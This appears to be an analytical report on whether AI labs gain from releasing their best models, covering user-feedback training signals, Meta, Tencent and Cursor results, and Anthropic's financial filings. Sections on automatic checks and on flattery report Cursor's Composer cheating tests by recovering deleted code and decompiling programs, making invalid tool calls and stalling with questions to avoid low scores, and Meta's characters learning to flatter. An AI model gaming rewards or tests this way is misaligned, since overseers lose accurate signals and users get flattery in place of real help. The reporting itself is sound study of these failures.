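In other markets, better accuracy hardly affects profit. People choose a television for its picture and size, so a maker that learns to recommend better programmes will not sell many more sets. Smart thermostats need little data to learn their owners' habits, so Nest, which made the first one, soon faced strong competition. Rivals can also copy an improvement once they see it, even without the data that led to it.

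Sometimes a rival cannot substitute other data, however much it has. Dennis Mortensen founded x.ai, a company that made an AI assistant for arranging meetings by email (no relation to Elon Musk's xAI). Asked in 2015 whether Google's huge collection of emails and calendars was a threat, he said that Google had no useful data, because none of it showed how people respond when a machine negotiates with them. To learn that, a company had to have such an assistant email people and record their replies. Mortensen had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point applies to any firm that holds back a new kind of product and has data only from an older one.

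## What user data adds to language models

Chatbot users explain what they want, complain about the answer and often fix it themselves, which gives a company more to learn from than clicks on search results. This data improves a model only after the developer turns it into a training signal, which is a target to imitate or a score to raise. Some signals need millions of users and others only a few thousand, so how much a lab loses by withholding its best model depends partly on which kind it relies on.

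### How a reaction becomes a training signal

Suppose someone compares two replies, A and B, and prefers A. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. It sets the scores so that the chance of a person preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If replies A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it scores two points higher, 88 percent. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that nobody has rated. The developer has the chat model write several replies to the same message, then uses reinforcement learning to make the chat model more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. Thumbs-up ratings work in a similar way, except that the reward model predicts whether a reply will get a thumbs-up.

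Developers can train a model to reproduce users' corrections without needing a score. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent does this with a tool that suggests code as programmers type. Suppose the tool suggests "total = price" and the programmer ends up with "total = price * quantity". The system records the code just before and after the suggestion, then waits until the programmer changes that surrounding code or moves to another file. It treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. A larger language model trims the answer to the part the programmer needed at that moment, and a checking step removes faulty or unsafe code. Tencent then trains the tool to produce the remaining answers from the surrounding code.

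Accepted suggestions work as rewards. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this for Tab, a completion model made by the coding company Cursor. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

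0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of -0.15. A model that maximises this reward will learn to show a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance.

Even ordinary conversation contains feedback. If a user replies "no, I meant the other file", a model that sees this message can usually identify what was wrong with the previous answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses this ability to train the model, moving its first answers closer to those it would give if it had already read the user's reply.

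When a user corrects a suggestion instead of only rejecting it, the developer learns both that the suggestion was wrong and what the right one was. A lab may therefore need far fewer users if it can collect corrections.

### Results from products in daily use

The best evidence on how much user data helps comes from companies that tested new models on people using their products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers Composer, a Cursor model that carries out whole programming tasks.

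| Product | Main source of feedback | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat characters | Paid annotators, with some signals from public users | Each new version against the current one, for a week | 7 of 8 versions did better, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth of engagement |
| Tencent's code completion | Developers at Tencent Cloud | The same service over five months, starting with a model trained without user data | Acceptance rose from 25.7% to 35.7% |
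| Cursor Tab | Public users | The new model against the previous one | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher accept rate |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Public users | A randomised test | Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell 3.13% |

Meta's tests have the clearest design. The company randomly gave users either the new version or the old one, usually with a tenth of traffic in each group. The tests measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth, which is how much active users used them.

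However, the tests compare whole versions of the product, so they do not isolate the value of user data. Some of the improvement in breadth came from letting the characters make pictures. Paid annotators also provided the main reward, because Meta found the public's reactions too noisy. It used only two of those reactions, a thumbs-up and whether the person kept chatting, to help choose examples for training. The public mainly supplied conversations for the annotators to judge and the model to train on.

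Meta had also improved the characters a great deal before their public launch in July 2024, while relying mostly on annotators and internal testers. In blind comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, annotators preferred the third version 37.4 percent of the time and the seventh, the last before launch, 46.2 percent. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in the second version to 7.5 percent in the seventh, and then only to 5.8 percent in the eighth.

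Engagement is also different from ability. The seventh version scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68 percent for the general model Meta started from. A lab that wants its model to do research would gain little from making it more engaging.

Cursor's figures for Tab suggest that the new model mostly reduced interruptions and hardly changed the amount of useful code. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. The new one would show 79 and users would accept 32 percent, again about 25, so they would reject about 54 instead of 75. Fewer interruptions matter to a programmer, but this is a modest result from a product that handles more than 400 million requests a day. The gains for Composer are smaller still, though they could add up because Cursor can repeat the process every five hours.

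Tencent's gain looks much larger. Its model's acceptance rate rose, which can happen when a model offers only easy suggestions, but the AI-written share of all code also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. So the model was contributing more code as well as timing its suggestions better.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from user data. The team spent the five months improving how it extracted, cleaned and mixed the data, and used a larger language model to prepare the examples. Some of that model's skill may have passed to the smaller one. To separate these effects, Tencent would have had to prepare as many examples from ordinary code with the same care and compare the results.

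### A lab's own staff as users

Tencent's users were developers at Tencent Cloud. More than 10,000 of them used the tool each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2 percent of one day's requests.

Most requests do not produce a usable example, and Dong and colleagues do not report the proportion that do. If one request in 55 did, one day would have been enough. A lab with 2,000 employees who used such a tool equally often would need five days.

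Training on data from these developers also improved the model's suggestions for people outside Tencent, so the model had learned more than one company's habits. Outside users accepted 37.6 percent of its suggestions, compared with 25.0 percent from the model trained without user data. The acceptance rate rose in every programming language the team reported, including from 24.8 to 41.8 percent in Python.

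This weakens the argument that a lab has to release its best model to collect user data. At least for code completion, a few thousand employees could probably produce enough corrections to improve a model a lot, and the improved model works for customers too. Similarly, after GitHub began training its coding assistant, Copilot, on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, though GitHub gives no figures.

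On April 24, 2026, GitHub also began using data from individual subscribers who do not opt out, because it expects more varied data to help with more kinds of work. A technology company's employees represent other programmers well but not nurses or tax lawyers, so a lab that relied on its staff could miss most of the problems that come up in other professions. This hardly matters for AI research, because nobody is better placed to correct a model's research than the lab's own researchers.

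Code completion is also an unusually easy case. Tencent's model has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than a frontier model. It predicts a short piece of code, and the programmer usually settles on the right answer within minutes. A frontier model may work for hours on a task with many acceptable outcomes. If 2,000 employees each gave it ten such tasks a day, the lab would collect 20,000 outcomes a day. However, it would be harder to tell which of the model's many decisions led to a bad outcome, and Tencent's results do not show how many examples a lab would need to work that out.

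Employees may also refuse. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes how Meta began recording keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screen images on its US staff's computers in April 2026. Meta told LeadDev that its models "need real examples" of how people use computers (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). So even with billions of users, Meta lacked the data it wanted, because scrolling through Instagram doesn't show how people fill in a spreadsheet.

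More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Some worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and others that it would help to replace employees. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the recordings, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September. Saving employees' corrections to a model's work is much less intrusive than recording everything they do, so a lab could probably do that without provoking such opposition. But upsetting staff makes leaks more likely, which would make it harder to keep a model secret.

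### Whether more data keeps helping

Dong and colleagues think user data could improve models indefinitely and might one day matter more than pretraining. They cite a test in which their model kept improving as they increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, with no sign of leveling off.

That range is too narrow to support such a large claim. Even under the square-root rule, where returns diminish throughout, a model with a 20 percent error rate at 30,000 examples would have a 7.7 percent error rate at 200,000. The improvement would look substantial throughout the range Tencent tested, but reaching 3 percent would take another 1.1 million examples.

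The test also covered only Python and did not involve users. The team measured how closely the model's code matched the wording of reference answers using BLEU, a score that can be low for correct code that is written differently. Some larger training sets produced worse results than smaller ones, which the team attributes to unstable training. 200,000 examples is also tiny compared with what a lab could collect from hundreds of millions of users.

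The many rare problems in work are a stronger reason to expect lasting benefits from user data. Companies have private software, odd rules and local habits that no public website describes, and a model is exposed to them only when somebody uses it there. Similarly, more data kept helping Cliqz with rare searches after it had stopped helping with popular ones. Dong and colleagues expect the resulting data to protect whichever company has the most widely used product. They have not shown this, since developers at a single company supplied all the data in their main experiment. But wide release would have its greatest advantage over internal testing on these rare problems.

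### Paid experts and automatic checks

A lab without user data can pay experts for something similar. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes half an hour to correct one answer. A training set as large as Tencent's, with 50,000 corrections, would cost $2.5 million, and one with a million corrections would cost $50 million. Either is a small expense for a company that plans to spend hundreds of billions on computing power.

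Paid annotation is slow and expensive, and it often fails to reflect how people really use a model, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Annotators also disagree. When Meta trained a reward model on judgments from single annotators, its accuracy on other such judgments barely rose, from 59.0 to 60.2 percent. On cases where three annotators had all agreed, it rose from 66.8 to 71.0 percent. The model had improved, but noise in the single judgments almost hid the improvement.

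For programming and mathematics, a lab often doesn't need human judgment because a computer can check the answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to create tasks that a computer can check. An AI agent removes one feature from a working program that has tests. The model being trained has to write the feature again, and it gets a reward if the tests pass. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

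Few companies have better access to programmers' reactions than Cursor, but it still relied heavily on artificial tasks to train Composer 2.5. It created harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, so much of the model's basic ability came from a company that had none of Cursor's user data.

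Models can cheat on automatic checks. Cursor's Composer 2.5 once found a leftover file that recorded part of a deleted function, and worked out the file's format to recover the answer. Another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it was supposed to write. Cursor caught both, but a lab that relies on automatically checked tasks has to watch for tricks that nobody anticipated.

Tests also reveal little about whether an explanation is clear or a model interrupts too often. A lab might ask another language model to judge these things or play the user. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that such judges miss part of what real users reveal. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that the person is much harder to simulate than the computer. User data therefore seems hardest to replace for taste, communication and unusual workplaces, and is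 easiest to replace for writing and testing code, which is a large part of AI research.

### Flattery, noise and contracts

User data can make a model worse. Meta found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying thank you or good night. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups learns to flatter. People also tend to reward the answer that follows a useful clarifying question but not the question itself, so the model learns to skip the question and write a long reply.

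The twelfth version of Meta's characters shows what can happen when a company optimizes too heavily for a score. On conversations from the public, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, a much higher rate than for successful versions, but on internal conversations the rate was only 43.7 percent. The new version also used far more emojis. When Meta released it to the public, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a reward model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

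Cursor's models also learned to game their users' reactions. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor threw out those examples instead of giving them a bad score. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward.

Asking people for ratings more often annoys them, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* tries to infer what they think of an answer from their mouse and eye movements. That would produce more data, but probably also more objections like those Meta's employees raised.

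Contracts limit the supply further. GitHub does not train on data from its Business and Enterprise customers, even though companies probably give Copilot some of its most valuable work. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the two companies launched a new AI agent in August 2026, while SpaceX was buying Cursor. Customers who fear that their confidential data could leak into training may insist on stricter terms.

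A lab's number of users can therefore be a poor guide to how much it can learn from them. If the main buyers of its best model would be companies that forbid training on their data, the lab gives up much less data by withholding the model than one would expect from the model's potential sales.

Some of the learning may happen outside the lab. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market in which a software company adapts a lab's model for its own customers. As the company uses the model, it learns the model's strengths and faults, which makes further work with it cheaper. The lab's model does not improve, but the software company becomes less likely to switch to a rival. This gives a lab a reason to sell widely even if its contracts bar it from using any data. It is a weaker reason to sell the best model, because experience with one model carries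 over to others in the same family, so a customer who learns to work with the lab's second-best model will also find its successor easier to use.

### Whether the data must come from the best model

The case for releasing the best model is strongest when training requires on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version being trained. If an old version often failed to save a file, users' complaints about that are of little use for training a new version that always saves it, and they don't reveal the new version's own mistakes.

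The method behind Tab requires suggestions from the current version of the model, because the calculation that shows how to change the model assumes that they came from it. After each update, Cursor gives the new version to users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time. A lab with 5,000 employees, each making as many requests as a Tencent developer, would need 18 to 24 days to collect that many. Cursor may not need them all, but Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions is noisy and needs large batches even with data from the current version. This speed is a real advantage of mass release, because a lab's staff could not match it.

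Meta tested a looser version of the idea by training two copies of a model, one on recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Both copies wrote their own replies, so only the conversations leading up to them differed. The copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6 percent better on depth of engagement and 1.6 percent better on breadth.

The annotators' judgments also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 61 percent of their choices in live chats from that month's batch, but only 50 to 51 percent in the batches from October to December, no better than chance. A lab that withholds a model for a year and relies on old ratings of a weaker one could therefore learn very little about what people would think of the withheld model.

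But those judgments came from paid annotators, and a lab can give annotators access to an unreleased model. On-policy data comes from running the current version of a model, and the mathematics is the same whether the public, an employee or an automatic test runs it. Composer 2.5, for example, produces on-policy data every time it attempts an artificial task. The need for fresh data is therefore a good reason to use a new model heavily, which a lab can do internally. It is a reason to sell the model only if the right feedback can come from no one but the public.

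Other kinds of user data can help train a model even if they were collected with a different one. In Tencent's system, the programmer's final code is a useful training target whichever model made the first suggestion. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* improved models by training them on WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with older versions of ChatGPT.

Meta used data from a smaller model to train a larger one. Its public characters were based on a model with 70 billion parameters because larger models cost more to run. Meanwhile, Meta used the same process to develop versions with 405 billion parameters, which it did not put into the product. The larger models wrote some of the replies that Meta then used to train the smaller ones. A lab could similarly hold back its best model and train it on customers' conversations with a cheaper one.

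A lab that collects user data from an older model while keeping a newer one internal will still miss some useful feedback. People give stronger models harder work, so conversations with the older model contain few examples of tasks it could not attempt. Jackson and colleagues expect that as coding agents take on longer jobs, feedback will become less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a finished result. Customers of a model that can work for ten minutes cannot judge what its successor does in ten hours. Releasing the newer model to a few demanding customers could provide some of this feedback, but people outside the lab would then know about the model.

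### Models that learn on the job

Most models today learn in separate rounds of training. If a model could instead learn from each day's work, as a new employee does, every copy in use could get better at its job. That might make wide release much more valuable.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how easily such learning can go wrong. Kongsilp had small models do 30 tasks a day, such as buying products in a simulated online shop, and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. He did this in 127 runs, which lasted from two weeks to a simulated year. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model.

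When a model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also had a separate model read the reactions of simulated users. One version counted polite disappointment as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A more careful version ignored unclear reactions. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to what a model could achieve by learning from the true results. But by day 60 they had declined and were no better than models that judged themselves, apparently because this version accepted so few examples.

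In a customer service test, simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The system that read their reactions interpreted them correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. More users would not fix this, because customers can't report that a refund never went through if they don't know it.

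These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a frontier model would go wrong. But uninformed users become a more serious problem as models improve, because better models do more work that customers cannot check.

If labs solve these problems, the effect on release will depend on whether they can combine what different copies learn. A million copies each doing 30 tasks a day for customers would do 30 million tasks a day, while 5,000 copies inside the lab would do 150,000. A lab that could pool the lessons would lose a lot by keeping its best model from customers, especially in professions that its own staff know little about. But many customers would forbid pooling for the same reasons they now forbid training on their data.

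If each copy of a model learns only about its own customer, as a smart thermostat does, customers will be reluctant to switch to a rival, and the lab might be able to hold back its best model for longer. But the lab would have to get customers using some model early, and what that model learned about them might not carry over to a later one. Kongsilp's adapters, for example, fit only the model they were trained with.

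Copies inside the lab would also learn on the job by running experiments, fixing training code and reading the lab's private results, with experts to correct them. A model that learned mainly from this work would get steadily better at AI research without any outside customers, and the lab would have strong reasons not to share what the model learned.

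## Does revenue depend on selling the best model?

A lab that withholds its best model can keep selling its next best, so it loses only the extra revenue the best model would have brought in. It has to weigh that revenue, and any user data it would miss, against the drawbacks of release.

### Gains and costs of a release

Suppose a lab is choosing between selling its best model and selling only its next best. It gains by releasing the best one if

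P + D > R + H + M.

- P is incremental profit, which is incremental revenue minus the extra cost of serving the customers who bring it in.
- D is the value of user data that the lab can get only through release.
- R is the value of the research the lab gives up when customers use chips that its researchers want.
- H is the loss from helping rivals, who can buy the model or copy some of its ability.
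- M is the expected cost of misuse and legal trouble, with each possible cost multiplied by its probability.

P already accounts for the cost of the chips, so R should include only what the research would have been worth beyond that cost. If a lab can rent as many chips as it likes at a steady price, it can supply both its customers and its researchers, and R is close to zero.

The amounts in this table are invented, in billions of dollars over three months. In the first case, the lab would earn $5 billion in profit with its best model on sale and $3 billion without it. There is also a 1 percent chance of misuse that would cost the lab $20 billion.

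| Invented case | P | D | R | H | M | Net gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are plentiful and the older model sells modestly | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 |
| Last year's model still sells well | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Chips are scarce | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chips are scarce and last year's model still sells well | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

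When last year's model still sells well, the lab would make $4.5 billion without releasing the new one. Its profit after a release is still $5 billion, but the new model adds only $0.5 billion of that, so the lab does better to keep the new model to itself. A shortage of chips also gives the lab a reason not to release. Customers would pay as much as before, but each chip used to serve them delays research worth more than the profit.

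A rival can reverse these results. If a rival starts selling something much better than the lab's older model, the lab's profit without releasing its new model might fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. P then rises to 3.5, and the lab gains $1.2 billion by releasing the new model even when chips are scarce.

The result also changes with time. M falls as the lab improves its safeguards, R falls as new data centres open, and H falls as rivals build equally good models. So a lab that was right to withhold a model in April may be right to sell it in June. But P also falls if rivals catch up while the lab waits.

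### Anthropic's accounts

Company accounts give some idea of P and R. Anthropic has published its accounts because it wants to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
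| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth over the previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

The first-quarter spending and loss were calculated by subtracting later quarters from longer totals. In the third quarter, the operating loss was $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on computing power rented at short notice, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations, which required no cash that quarter. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so it is almost useless as a measure of sales.

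Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months of the end of September. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. About half of the total is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

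The commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars.

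At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about 1.5 percent of what it has committed to spend. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Seventy-nine percent of revenue depends on how much customers use. If Anthropic's products fell behind, its revenue could drop within weeks while its bills stayed the same. The company therefore badly needs to sell something competitive, though this need not be its best model.

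A lab may be able to sell its best model only to its largest customers and still keep most of the extra revenue the model would bring in. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together provided 74 percent of revenue, while the other 40 million or so provided the rest. A model available to 11,900 customers would hardly be secret, but the lab could check who was using it and for what.

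Such checks matter because some of the revenue from wide release comes from customers who also cause harm. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of them were copying Claude or planning crimes. But when Anthropic enforces its rules against such customers, it gives up their revenue as it prevents the harm they do.

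### Growth while Mythos was withheld

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the quarter when it was withholding its best model. The public could not buy Mythos Preview in the second quarter. Fable 5, the first public model of similar ability, was on sale for only three days in June before the export controls. Revenue still rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April.

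So a lab can withhold its best model for a quarter and still grow extremely fast. This is evidence against the idea that a lab's sales collapse as soon as it holds something back. But the published figures don't show how much more Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos Preview. They would be the same even if revenue would otherwise have tripled to $14.2 billion, in which case withholding the model cost about $2.6 billion in one quarter.

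Several other things were also pushing revenue up:

- Customers got new models, just not the best one: Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 on April 16 and then Opus 4.8.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was spreading quickly. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit it with Anthropic's lead in making money from AI, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it "the biggest catalyst" of growth.
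- Growth had begun earlier. The number of companies spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year doubled from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.
- Partners may have paid to use Mythos Preview, and news of its abilities may have attracted customers to other Claude models.
- Anthropic was getting more computing power. In May it made the first of a series of deals to rent chips from SpaceX, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports.

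How much revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos depends partly on whether the company had spare computing power. If it did, each sale of Mythos would have been extra income. If it was already selling all the computing power it could spare, Mythos would mostly have displaced sales of Opus, and Anthropic would have gained only from Mythos's higher price.

Anthropic was withholding its best model while its second best, Opus 4.7, was about as good as anything its competitors sold. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Opus 4.7 scores 156.2, compared with 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 158.2 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a week after Opus 4.7. The uncertainty in these scores is larger than the differences between them.

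Anthropic had a better model on general sale in the third quarter than in the second, because Fable 5 came back on July 1. But revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. That doesn't show that selling Fable 5 slowed Anthropic's growth, and we should be equally careful about what we conclude from the second quarter.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a "rough patch" in which Claude became less useful in practice compared with rival models. He mentions that people disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also notes claims that customers use less AI in summer. Williams says demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz's explanation fits the invented example above, in which a lab loses more by withholding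 its best model when rivals improve. If he is right, Anthropic could afford to withhold Mythos in April but perhaps not in August.

### Switching to better models and to cheaper ones

Many companies have accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to Sacra they routinely move work between them when a new release changes which model does a task best. A programmer can often redirect requests to a different model with a small change to the code. A lab that withholds its best model while rivals release theirs should therefore expect to lose some work soon, although Sacra gives no figures on how much moves or how fast.

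Customers also leave for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. If labs kept their best models for their own products, as Big Technology suggests they might, many more software companies would have a reason to move their spending to another lab.

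Other customers are switching to cheaper models. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the home appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses doing this was "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A lab that is losing customers to cheaper models, rather than better ones, will not solve the problem by releasing its most expensive model.

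OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models, gives some idea of how popular cheap models are. In one week in August, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, ranked third by the amount of text processed, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The amount of text is a poor measure of spending, because cheap models bring in much less money for the same amount of text. But the ranking suggests that a lab could withhold its best model and still keep much of its customers' work.

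Anthropic's prices can be used to estimate roughly how much revenue it would lose by withdrawing Fable 5.1. It charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable and $20 for Opus 5.5. Suppose Fable brings in $5 billion a quarter, an invented figure, out of third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. If every Fable customer switched to Opus and used the same number of tokens, revenue would fall by $3 billion, or 18 percent. The loss would be smaller if Opus needed more attempts to finish the same work, because customers would buy more tokens. If they all went to a rival instead, revenue would fall by $5 billion, or 29 percent.

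Anthropic would save little by not serving those customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, a margin of 85 percent. Palazzolo highlights the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. At that margin, each dollar of lost sales costs the lab about 85 cents before research and other overheads. The margin on the best model may well be lower, because larger models usually cost more to run.

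The price of any given ability also falls quickly. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year. A lab that kept a model internal for a year before selling it could not expect to charge as much as it could have at first.

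Anthropic's prices have fallen far more slowly. Lower prices for new versions and discounts in contracts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is 3 or 4 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. It can keep its prices up because it keeps replacing its models with better ones. A lab that kept selling the same model for a year would probably have to cut the price drastically or lose most of its customers.

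### How far behind a lab can sell

A lab can withhold its best model and still keep improving its products by selling models that are always some months behind it. Whether customers stay then depends on how close competitors are to the lab's best model.

According to Epoch AI, from January 2026 the best models with openly downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so open models were further behind in ability than "four months" may suggest. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on April 20, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which was released the previous November.

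These scores end in May 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reached the frontier, so for a time the lag must have been much shorter than four months. The closed labs have since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2. American companies offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one reason for a business to prefer a closed model.

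Suppose a lab's internal model is L months ahead of the best model any rival sells, and the lab's products are W months behind its internal model. If everyone progresses at the same speed, the lab's products are L − W months ahead of the best rival's. If open models trail that rival by four months, the lab's products are L − W + 4 months ahead of the best free alternative.

A lab with a three-month lead can sell products three months behind its internal model and still match its best rival. If its products are six months behind, they trail the rival's by three months and are only one month ahead of models that anyone can download. At nine months behind, the downloadable models are better. A lab with no lead can keep its products only four months behind its internal model before downloadable models catch up.

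A lab that is only slightly ahead cannot withhold its best model for long without damaging its sales, but a lab that is far ahead can. If its internal model is a year ahead of everyone else's, it can sell products 11 months behind that model and still have the best products on the market. Competition would therefore not force a lab to release a secret model much better than anything on sale. This weakens the commercial argument, because such a model is the possibility that worries people most.

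The lab would still give up a great deal of money, because customers would pay much more for a model a year ahead than for one a month ahead. But it could choose to do without that money, whereas a lab losing its customers has little choice.

Rivals may also withhold their best models. If OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products six months behind their internal models, neither loses customers to the other, and each has less reason to release first. The main commercial pressure then comes from open models and from labs that don't hold back their best models. The companies don't need to agree to this, since each may find that it loses less revenue by withholding when its competitors do the same. But the first to release its best model could win many customers, at least until the other responded.

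### Chips for customers and chips for research

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers and most went to research and development. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was all for computing, it made up 27 percent of the total. Kahn's article puts the cost of computing for research alone at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds Anthropic's total spending on computing, so the figure probably also includes salaries and other research costs.

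The split limits how much research a lab can gain by withholding a model. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers altogether in the first half of the year, it could have given its researchers about 37 percent more computing power. Withholding only the best model would free much less. If that model used half of the customers' share, and its users moved to an older model that needed half as much computing power, the researchers would get about 9 percent more.

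That gain is modest compared with losing perhaps a fifth of revenue, which also pays for chips. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, so a lab that turns away customers to save chips this quarter may be able to afford fewer next quarter.

The money helps only if somebody has chips to sell. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing, $5 billion, went on short-term capacity. The company says this "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under its long-term contracts. So chips were scarce enough to be expensive, but Anthropic could still get them, and it paid the higher price and accepted a loss while Fable remained on sale. The reported accounts don't show how much of the expensive capacity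 went to customers and how much to research, but Anthropic decided it was worth paying extra to supply both.

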